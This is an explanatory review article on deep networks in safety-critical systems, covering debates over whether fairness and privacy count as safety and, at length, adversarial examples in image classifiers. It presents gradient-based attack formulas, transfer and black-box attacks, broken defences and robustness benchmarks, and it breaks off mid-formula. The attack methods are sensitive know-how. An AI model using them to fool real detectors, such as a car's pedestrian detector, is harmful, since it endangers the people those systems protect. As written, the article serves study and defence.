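# Robustness, fairness and privacy of deep networks in safety-critical systems

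## What do robustness, fairness and privacy have to do with safety?

Deep networks are computer models that turn raw data, such as the pixels of a camera image, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian". Since about 2010, engineers have put them into cars, hospitals, aircraft and robots, where a wrong output can injure someone. Robustness researchers study whether a network still works when somebody tampers with its inputs or when conditions change. Fairness researchers study whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. Privacy researchers study whether it reveals information about the people whose data was used to train it. Most researchers consider robustness part of safety, but they have argued for a decade over whether fairness and privacy are too.

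### How a network learns from examples

A deep network consists of many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A popular function, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) works through a toy network with two inputs, 0 and 1. A neuron with weights 4 and 1 computes 4×0 + 1×1 = 1 and passes on 1. Its neighbour, with weights 0 and −2, computes −2 and passes on 0. Real networks repeat this arithmetic through dozens of layers, with millions or billions of weights. The last layer holds one number for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the largest number.

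Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Engineers collect examples with known answers, say street images in which people have marked every pedestrian, and pick a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on one example. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that gives the right label 90 per cent scores about 0.1, and one that gives it 1 per cent scores about 4.6. Training is the search for weights w that make the average loss over all n examples small:

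L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)]

Here ℓ₁(w) is the loss on the first example, and so on. The search starts from random weights. A program takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all of them a tiny step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times.

After training, the engineers measure accuracy on a test set of examples they held back. A high score is evidence that the network performs well on average, but it may still fail often on a small group. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them children, and the detector fails to see 100 people, all of them children. Its accuracy is 99 per cent, but it misses half of the children.

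Rare cases disappear from the score in the same way. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses stop signs as an example. A car should recognize a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, but ignore one on a T-shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Each case is so rare that a test set may not include it. Hostile inputs are worse, because an attacker does not choose images at random. If one pattern in a trillion fools the detector, it adds nothing measurable to the test error, but an attacker will choose that pattern to print on a jacket.

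Even a network's average performance on a test set holds only while real conditions resemble that set. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) states that most learned systems are sure to perform well only if training and test data follow identical distributions, a condition it calls "difficult to check and rare in practice". The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) points out that, for cars, changes in the weather or the camera set-up are enough to break this condition.

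### Why learned functions trouble safety engineers

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Huang and colleagues explain that before an aircraft or car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to demonstrate to a certification authority that the product behaves correctly with respect to a set of high-level requirements. With ordinary software, if the brakes are required to engage within a tenth of a second of a collision warning, an engineer can point to the lines of code that do this and the tests that exercise them, so an inspector can trace the requirement to the code and back.

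The requirement "detect every person in the road" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to turn it into rules about pixels, which is why engineers use a network for pedestrian detection. The network learns its weights from training examples, which replace the missing specification, and the weights replace the code. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, engineers can test such a network only case by case, struggle to locate the cause of an error, and cannot remove it with a short patch because the network has no separate modules to repair. Retraining changes all the weights together, so an engineer who fixes one error has to check everything else again.

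Amodei and colleagues note that researchers have formally verified the entire US federal system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but warn that the same kind of proof is often infeasible for modern machine learning. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, draws a similar comparison with control theory, which lets engineers build aircraft and cars with an extremely low, validated chance of failure. Learned systems come without such guarantees. Safety standards and the structured arguments known as safety cases are meant to fill the gap, using evidence about data and testing in place of evidence about code.

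### One detector and three kinds of failure

Take a single network that finds pedestrians in the images from a car's front camera.

A car's detector may miss a pedestrian because his jacket has a printed sticker designed to fool it, or because of fog. Both are robustness failures. For the sticker, an engineer needs a threat model, which *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It would specify, for example, whether the attacker can tamper with the camera or only print a pattern, and whether she has a copy of the weights or can only watch how the car behaves. Without such details, a claim that a detector resists attack means little. For fog, the engineer needs only a description of the conditions in which the car will drive.

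The detector may also work well for adults but badly for children in clear weather, perhaps because the training images contained few children and because children fill fewer pixels. Computing the miss rate, the share of real pedestrians that the network fails to detect, separately for each group would show this difference. Researchers have found such gaps between children and adults in tests of real detectors.

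Privacy failures are different because they can happen even if the detector never misses a pedestrian and the car never hits anyone. The carmaker trained the detector on street footage full of identifiable people, showing their faces, their clothes and the doors they were leaving. Networks can store details of individual training examples in their weights, so someone who has a copy of the network, or can query it enough times, may be able to recover some of that footage or establish that a particular person was in it.

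Training reduces a network's average loss, but robustness, fairness and privacy each concern something else. Robustness researchers look for the worst input within a stated range of changes. Fairness researchers compute the average for each group and look at the group that the network serves worst. Privacy researchers set accuracy aside and compare two networks, one trained with a person's record and one without it, to see whether an observer could tell them apart. Dealing with one of these concerns does not appear to address the others.

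### From 2010 to 2026

In 2010 most computer vision researchers still designed by hand the features their programs looked for. That changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the yearly ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the images, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years deep networks dominated the field, and carmakers and medical-imaging firms were building systems with them.

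In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep networks mislabel an image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. By 2015, researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot engaged drove into a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing its driver. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In an audit published the same year, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis products made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. Research followed the news coverage. Most of the 202 papers on the safety and trustworthiness of deep networks that Huang and colleagues surveyed in 2018 were from after 2017.

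Since then, it has become usual for developers to train one very large network on broad data and for other firms to adapt it to particular jobs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading general-purpose systems of this kind each week. This change matters for robustness, fairness and privacy because a firm that adapts such a model did not choose its training data and often cannot inspect it. A weakness to certain inputs, poor performance for some group or a memorised record can pass from one network into many products.

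### Whether all of this is safety

Amodei and colleagues wrote one of the best-known statements of the narrower view of safety. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorted them by where the design went wrong. The designer might set the wrong objective, be unable to check the right one often enough, or have the right objective but let the system learn from poor data. They said they strongly supported work on privacy and fairness, but listed both near the end under related efforts and called accidents "another class of problem". They took this approach because they wanted problems precise enough for experiments and thought that talk of superintelligence had made the subject needlessly speculative.

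The pedestrian detector's problems fit this scheme only in part. Fog is inside it, since a shift in the data is one of the paper's five research problems. The sticker is outside, because the paper puts malicious attacks under security, which it lists with privacy and fairness as a related topic. The recovered footage is a privacy problem, so it is clearly outside too. The missed child can be described as discrimination, which belongs on the list of related topics, but it also meets the paper's own definition of an accident if it is described as a harmful, unexpected result of poorly curated training data. For systems that can kill, then, even the narrow meaning of safety already includes a good part of fairness.

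Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, make a deeper objection, that the scheme relies on what the designer intended. They compared three of the five research problems with real cases. The two fatal crashes looked at first like technical failures, because Tesla's system did not distinguish the white side of the lorry from the sky and Uber's did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could review their safety drivers' behaviour and rarely did, and it blamed an inadequate safety culture. In the Tesla case, the key causes it named included the driver's overreliance on automation and a weak method of checking that the driver was paying attention. A better-trained network might have prevented either death, but neither of these findings is about a property of a network.

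Raji and Dobbe connect privacy to what Amodei and colleagues call negative side effects. The original example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase nobody told it to avoid. Raji and Dobbe reply that in practice the builder often knows about the harm, and it falls on somebody else. Netflix improved its film recommendations through a public contest that exposed subscribers' viewing records, and it took a lawsuit to defend the subscribers' interests. Deep face recognition needs millions of faces, which its developers gather by compromising the privacy of the people pictured. Their strongest point is that if safety means a system does what its designer intended, a harm the designer foresaw and accepted can never count as a safety failure. This point does not depend on how representative their cases are. The cases are few and hand-picked, so they show that treating safety failures as accidents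 leaves out some harms, but not how often that matters.

Another of their cases suggests that protecting privacy can also work against safety, by leaving a system with worse data to learn from. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool, built on IBM's Watson, to advise cancer doctors. Health privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The tool's advice was often too general to help, and it adapted poorly to new evidence. When regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors rewrote their lung-cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The project ended without any doctor trusting the tool with a patient.

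Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the widest definition of AI safety, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrast it with two rival definitions, one that limits AI safety to catastrophes from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that the wide definition explains what existing safety research has in common, and that it makes people compare harms on their merits instead of by field. They answer the objection that this definition covers everything by saying that much work on power, legitimacy and justice is not about reducing harm and so falls outside it. By the same reasoning, some fairness research would also fall outside safety. A higher miss rate for children is plainly a harm, but critics dispute whether unfairness in general reduces to measurable harm.

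Governments have lately moved towards narrower meanings of AI safety. According to The Independent, when Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would not focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was among the critics quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The *International AI Safety Report* also narrowed its scope. Its 2025 edition covered bias and privacy, while the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds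 that evidence about frontier risks is especially uncertain and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, can assess the rest.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they address into eight types. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted inputs, wrong labels and unusual cases. Adversarial attacks and shifting data each formed a separate type, and only some papers in the group on undesirable behaviour discussed threats to human existence. The review is good evidence against equating AI safety with the prevention of extinction, but much weaker evidence about fairness and privacy, because of how the papers were selected. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers containing forms of the words "safe", "robust" and "align", and dropped any whose stated motivation did not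 include a need for safe AI. These search terms favoured robustness papers and excluded any paper on unequal miss rates that used none of those words. Privacy appears only in small parts of other categories.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared the two literatures directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from the two main conferences on AI ethics, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. The scoring involves judgement, and their own first ratings agreed with the model's only moderately, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found a similar split in co-authorship, with more than 80 per cent of collaborations staying inside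 one field. Privacy methods appear in both fields, while fairness is studied mostly in ethics and robustness mostly in safety. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh credit with truly joining the two fields, none deals with robustness to attack, so none addresses, for example, whether hardening a pedestrian detector against stickers makes it worse at seeing children.

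## How can a small change to the input make a network fail?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". The researchers made barely visible changes to photographs that a network had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled all of them "ostrich", including those of a bus and a temple. The method worked on every image and every network they tried.

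Random changes to the input do far less harm than changes designed to cause errors. When the same researchers added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. With designed changes about one sixteenth as large, it classified none correctly.

### What counts as a small change

Write x for an image, stored as a list of numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), y for its correct label, and f(x) for the network's answer. For a perturbation budget r, an adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that satisfies two conditions:

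size(δ) ≤ r and f(x + δ) ≠ y

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives essentially this definition. The definition makes sense only if y is still the right label for the altered image, so r must be small.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to the input in one of two ways. The maximum-per-pixel measure is the largest change to any single number in the input. The Euclidean measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a maximum-per-pixel size of 0.004 and a Euclidean size of about 1.5. Changing one number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both. Neither measure matches human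 eyesight well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change under both, but nobody would notice it.

### Searching for the worst change

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker does the reverse: she holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single problem that covers most earlier attacks:

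maximise ℓ(x + δ, y) over every δ with size(δ) ≤ r

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which has no layers, only a weighted sum of the inputs as its score: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose a positive score means "pedestrian". An attacker who may change each number by at most r lowers the score fastest by subtracting r wherever the weight is positive and adding r wherever it is negative. Every number then pushes the score the same way, and the total drop is r × n × m, where n is how many numbers there are and m is the average size of a weight. For the photograph above, with an average weight of 0.01 and r = 1/255, the drop is

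150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The score falls from 3 to −2.9, although no pixel visibly changes. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic formula, its confidence that there is a pedestrian falls from 95 per cent to 5. Random pixel changes of the same size would nearly cancel out, because they would raise the score about as often as they lowered it. If all the weights had the same size, these random changes would typically move the score by only about 0.015.

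Deep networks are not linear, but over a short enough distance most of them are close to it. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers g₁, …, gₙ, one for each input number, that gives how fast the loss rises as that input rises. For a small change,

ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is the linear case again, with the gradient in place of the weights. The sum is largest when each δᵢ equals +r where gᵢ is positive and −r where it is negative, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

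x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y))

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes little computation because the attacker needs only one gradient, which comes from the same backward pass that training uses. With r = 0.25 on handwritten digits, which people can still read easily, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. If the change is measured by Euclidean distance instead, the best single step is r times the gradient divided by its length, so the pixels that the loss is most sensitive to change most.

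A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image, although the gradient may change along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(xₜ, y))]

The symbol Π stands for projection, which under the maximum-per-pixel measure resets any number that has moved more than r from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and keeps every number between 0 and 1. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and run the search several times. To make the network give a particular wrong answer, they lower the loss for that answer instead of raising it for the right one.

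Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at points far apart but with almost the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss. The evidence is good but comes from experiments, so even if the search finds no way to fool a network, an adversarial example may still exist.

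### Attackers who cannot see the weights

Computing a gradient this way requires a copy of the weights. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the network, and black-box if the attacker can use only the network's outputs. A black-box attacker who receives the probability of every label can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the probabilities change. An attacker who receives only the final label generally needs many more queries.

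An attacker may not need to query the target network at all. She can train her own network on similar data, use its gradients to make an image that fools it, and show that image to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether changes that fool one network also fool another by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and training separate networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on the first half caused errors in a network trained on the second half only 5.9 per cent of the time. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the figure rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same strength. Keeping a network's weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. The two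 networks shared many weaknesses despite having no training images in common, which is puzzling.

### Are networks too linear?

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples occupy tiny regions of the input space, too rare to appear in a test set but close to almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a much simpler cause. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and when a nearly linear function has many inputs, tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output, as in the calculation above.

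"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that networks fail this way because they behave too much like linear models. A method that treats the network as linear fools it most of the time. Plain linear classifiers have the same weakness. Altering the images raised the error rate of one that told 3s from 7s from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. Moving an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction produced long unbroken stretches of wrong answers, which does not fit the idea that such errors lie in tiny pockets. The paper proposes that the same altered image can fool different networks because networks trained on the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier. When a linear classifier also got an image built to fool a deep network wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time.

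*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the original score also grows with the number of inputs, n, so a change of fixed size need not overturn it. That is true if the weights line up with the image. If they point in an unrelated direction, most terms in the score cancel and it grows only with the square root of n, while the attack's effect on it grows with n. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore makes the argument only for scores that are small compared with the weights, a condition that a trained classifier is not guaranteed to meet.

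The other objection to the linear explanation comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A network built from rectified linear units is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and the paper counted the region boundaries between images and their altered copies. The two usually lay in different regions, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more boundaries than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but it refutes only the strict version, in which both images lie in the same region. A looser version, in which the slope stays similar across regions, could still hold and would explain why the one-step attack works so well.

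### Is it a matter of geometry?

Shafahi and colleagues asked whether any classifier at all could avoid adversarial examples. Their simplest result concerns data spread over the surface of a sphere. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere and everything within one hundredth of a radius of it cover 50.5 per cent of the surface. In n dimensions, the share within distance r of a half-sphere of radius 1 is at least

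1 − √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)r²/2)

On a unit sphere in n = 150,528 dimensions, more than 99.9 per cent of points lie within a distance r = 0.01 of any given hemisphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, any other region covering at least half the sphere has a neighbourhood at least as large. So if any classifier gives the label "pedestrian" to no more than half the sphere, almost every point with that label is close to a point with a different label. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a related result for an artificial dataset of spheres, where even a small error rate forces the average point to lie close to a misclassified one.

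The guarantee assumes that the images of a class are spread out, and it can disappear if they are packed into a tiny part of the space. The guarantee is also weak for images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1 when the budget limits the change per pixel, as it does in many attacks. Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubted that the number of pixels was the real cause. They proved that enlarging handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the budget grows to match. They also found that small colour photographs were much easier to attack than digits with about the same number of inputs, and concluded that the complexity of the images mattered more.

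Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on real photographs in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content. As resolution rose, each class filled an exponentially smaller share of the space, the opposite of what most of the theorems require. Networks still became easier to fool, so the theorems cannot be the whole explanation for real images. The finding does not contradict the result about enlarged digits, which concerns the best possible classifier rather than trained ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data or from the way networks are built.

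### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the cause lies in the data. It defined a feature as any quantity computed from the image that correlates with the label. Some features, such as the shape of an ear, stay correlated with the label when an attacker makes small changes to the image. Others predict the label well on ordinary images, but a change too small for people to see can reverse that correlation. Training rewards both kinds equally, so networks learn to use both.

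"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial changes are meaningless quirks of the network they fool. The researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label. For example, the network might label a picture "cat" when any person would still see a dog. They stored each altered image under its wrong label, trained a new network on only these images, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. If the changes were meaningless, the new network should have scored about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, it scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training.

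In a harder version of the experiment, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so that all the dogs, for example, were labelled cats. A network that relied on visible shapes would have called real dogs cats and done worse than guessing, but the trained network classified 43.7 per cent of real images correctly. This is strong evidence that adversarial changes can carry real information about the classes. It also offers a natural explanation for transfer, because two networks trained on different photographs of dogs and cats can pick up the same invisible features.

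But the experiment does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and that a new network cannot learn the classes from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and argues that researchers should treat them separately.

### Too many features in too little space

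Researchers have recently looked for the cause inside the network. A layer with 512 neurons can represent more than 512 features if it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Turning on one feature then slightly turns on others that overlap with it. This interference stays small for ordinary images because they activate few features at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that no ordinary image produces, and the interference adds up much as the pixel changes did in the linear case.

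Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small artificial networks in which they could control how much the features overlapped. The input changes found by projected gradient descent closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps. When they gave the network enough room to keep every class separate, all 1,000 attacks failed. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5 to 98 per cent as they altered the data so that different networks arranged their features alike.

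The results are less clear on real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared each attack's side effects on uninvolved classes with the effects they predicted from overlaps in the last layer. The correlation was 0.89 when the networks had two dimensions to represent the ten classes, but only 0.16 when they had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap in that layer cannot be the only cause. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples but is not necessary for them.

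Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition might be the main cause. In small artificial networks, they found that increasing superposition made attacks easier and that training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In an ordinary image network, they could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure. That result could be partly a side effect of the network becoming robust. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training on attacked inputs makes a network abandon fragile features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. The same paper found that the dropped features had interfered with others more than the retained ones did, so both explanations may apply to the same features. To separate the explanations, researchers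 would need to change the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network without changing its training data, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

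## Can training make a network resist adversarial inputs?

The most direct defence is to attack the network while it is still learning. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most researchers now use. Instead of making the average loss small on the training images as they are, adversarial training looks for weights w that make it small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

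minimise over w: (1/n) × [M₁(w) + M₂(w) + … + Mₙ(w)]

Here Mᵢ(w) is the largest value that the loss on image i can reach under any change δ with size(δ) ≤ r. Researchers call this a min-max problem, because it has a maximisation inside a minimisation. The inner part is the attacker's search from the previous section, and the outer part is ordinary training. A program alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of training images and give each a random change within the budget.
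2. Hold the weights fixed and run projected gradient descent on every image. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 with r = 8/255.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed, keep their correct labels, and move the weights a small step to lower the loss on them.
4. Go on to the next batch. When an image comes up again, attack it afresh, because the weights have changed.

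Step 3 does not obviously help, since the new weights may have a different worst change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that if the loss is smooth and the program has found the true worst change, a small enough step that lowers the loss for that change also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for a deep network, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

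Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks this way on handwritten digits, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. A network trained against the one-step gradient sign method with large perturbations learned to handle the narrow range of images that this method produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

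Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the computation in forward passes, which are single runs of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes about three. Theirs took about 27, nine times as many, and ten attack steps accounted for 20 of those. Part of the rest came from their loss, which penalises both wrong answers on the clean image and any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions.

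### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for defenses that required less computation, and for several years they seemed to find them. They usually tested a defense by running projected gradient descent on the defended network and reporting its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly. But an attack that follows the gradient can fail because the gradient gives no useful direction, even when adversarial examples are still as close to the original images as before.

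Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. One of these, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, so 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 80 per cent on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran images forward through the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding were smooth. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30 per cent, lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

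Other defences used randomness to hide the gradient. One switched off neurons at random, so the gradient changed each time the attacker computed it. Averaging ten of these gradients at every step reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Two other defences, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close variant of it, held up as well as reported.

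Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole picture. A larger budget should bring more successes, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. If a defence fails any of these checks, the attack is probably failing because the gradients are hidden, not because the network is robust. Passing all five proves little, however. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers came to treat the list as sufficient proof that gradients were not hidden, although some defences that add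 random noise hide them without showing all the signs.

A better test is an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. The result still depends on how hard the attacker tries, and the people testing a defence are usually its inventors. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked on all 13, and the paper concluded that such attacks cannot be automated.

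### A standard attack and a public table

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated a minimum test of robustness. Their AutoAttack suite runs four attacks with no settings for the user to choose, and an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve their step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. Another searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

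The two gradient versions use different losses because the usual one can easily make a network seem robust when it isn't. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it brings the probability of the label it picks so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein built a second loss from a ratio of score differences, which such scaling does not affect. One defended network still classified 89.48 per cent of images correctly under the version with the usual loss, but none under the version with the new loss.

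When tested with AutoAttack, 48 of 49 networks from recent papers had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight of those. These figures exclude defences that use randomness.

Many of these networks now appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and the defences at the bottom of its CIFAR-10 table did not work. One network, trained to keep the classes far apart in its hidden layers, had a reported robust accuracy of 32.32 per cent, which fell to 0.28 per cent on re-testing. Another fell from 15.5 to 0.26 per cent. A third keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, which makes its gradient change abruptly. Its reported 52.4 per cent fell to 18.5 under AutoAttack and to 7.4 under the same kinds of attack with more restarts. All three networks classify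 most unaltered images correctly, so ordinary use would not reveal the problem.

Researchers could in principle design defences specifically to beat AutoAttack. To discourage this, the leaderboard's organisers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, as the paper *RobustBench* explains. In 2024, a method called MeanSparse added an extra operation to the leading network and raised its score under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An attack adapted to that operation lowered the score to 73.10 per cent, erasing the apparent gain.

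### Progress since 2018

The figures below come from the RobustBench table as it stood in April 2026. They are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of r = 8/255, which lets an attacker change each number in the image by up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
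| With extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. The synthetic images come from generators trained to imitate CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training photographs. The 2024 leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still ranked first in April 2026. Every robust accuracy here is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. Only a mathematical proof could provide a lower limit.

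On the larger photographs of ImageNet, researchers usually halve the budget to r = 4/255. Croce and Hein measured 63.4 per cent clean and 27.6 per cent robust accuracy for a network from 2019. Of the four strong recent networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the best reached 79.7 per cent clean and 62.3 per cent robust accuracy. The robust figures come from samples of 1,000 images, so they could be off by a few points, but robust accuracy has still more than doubled.

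### How far more data and computing can go

Since the record has risen along with the amount of training data, Bartoldson and colleagues asked where that would end. They trained eight sizes of network, with between 6 and 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula of the kind that researchers use to plan large language models:

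L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

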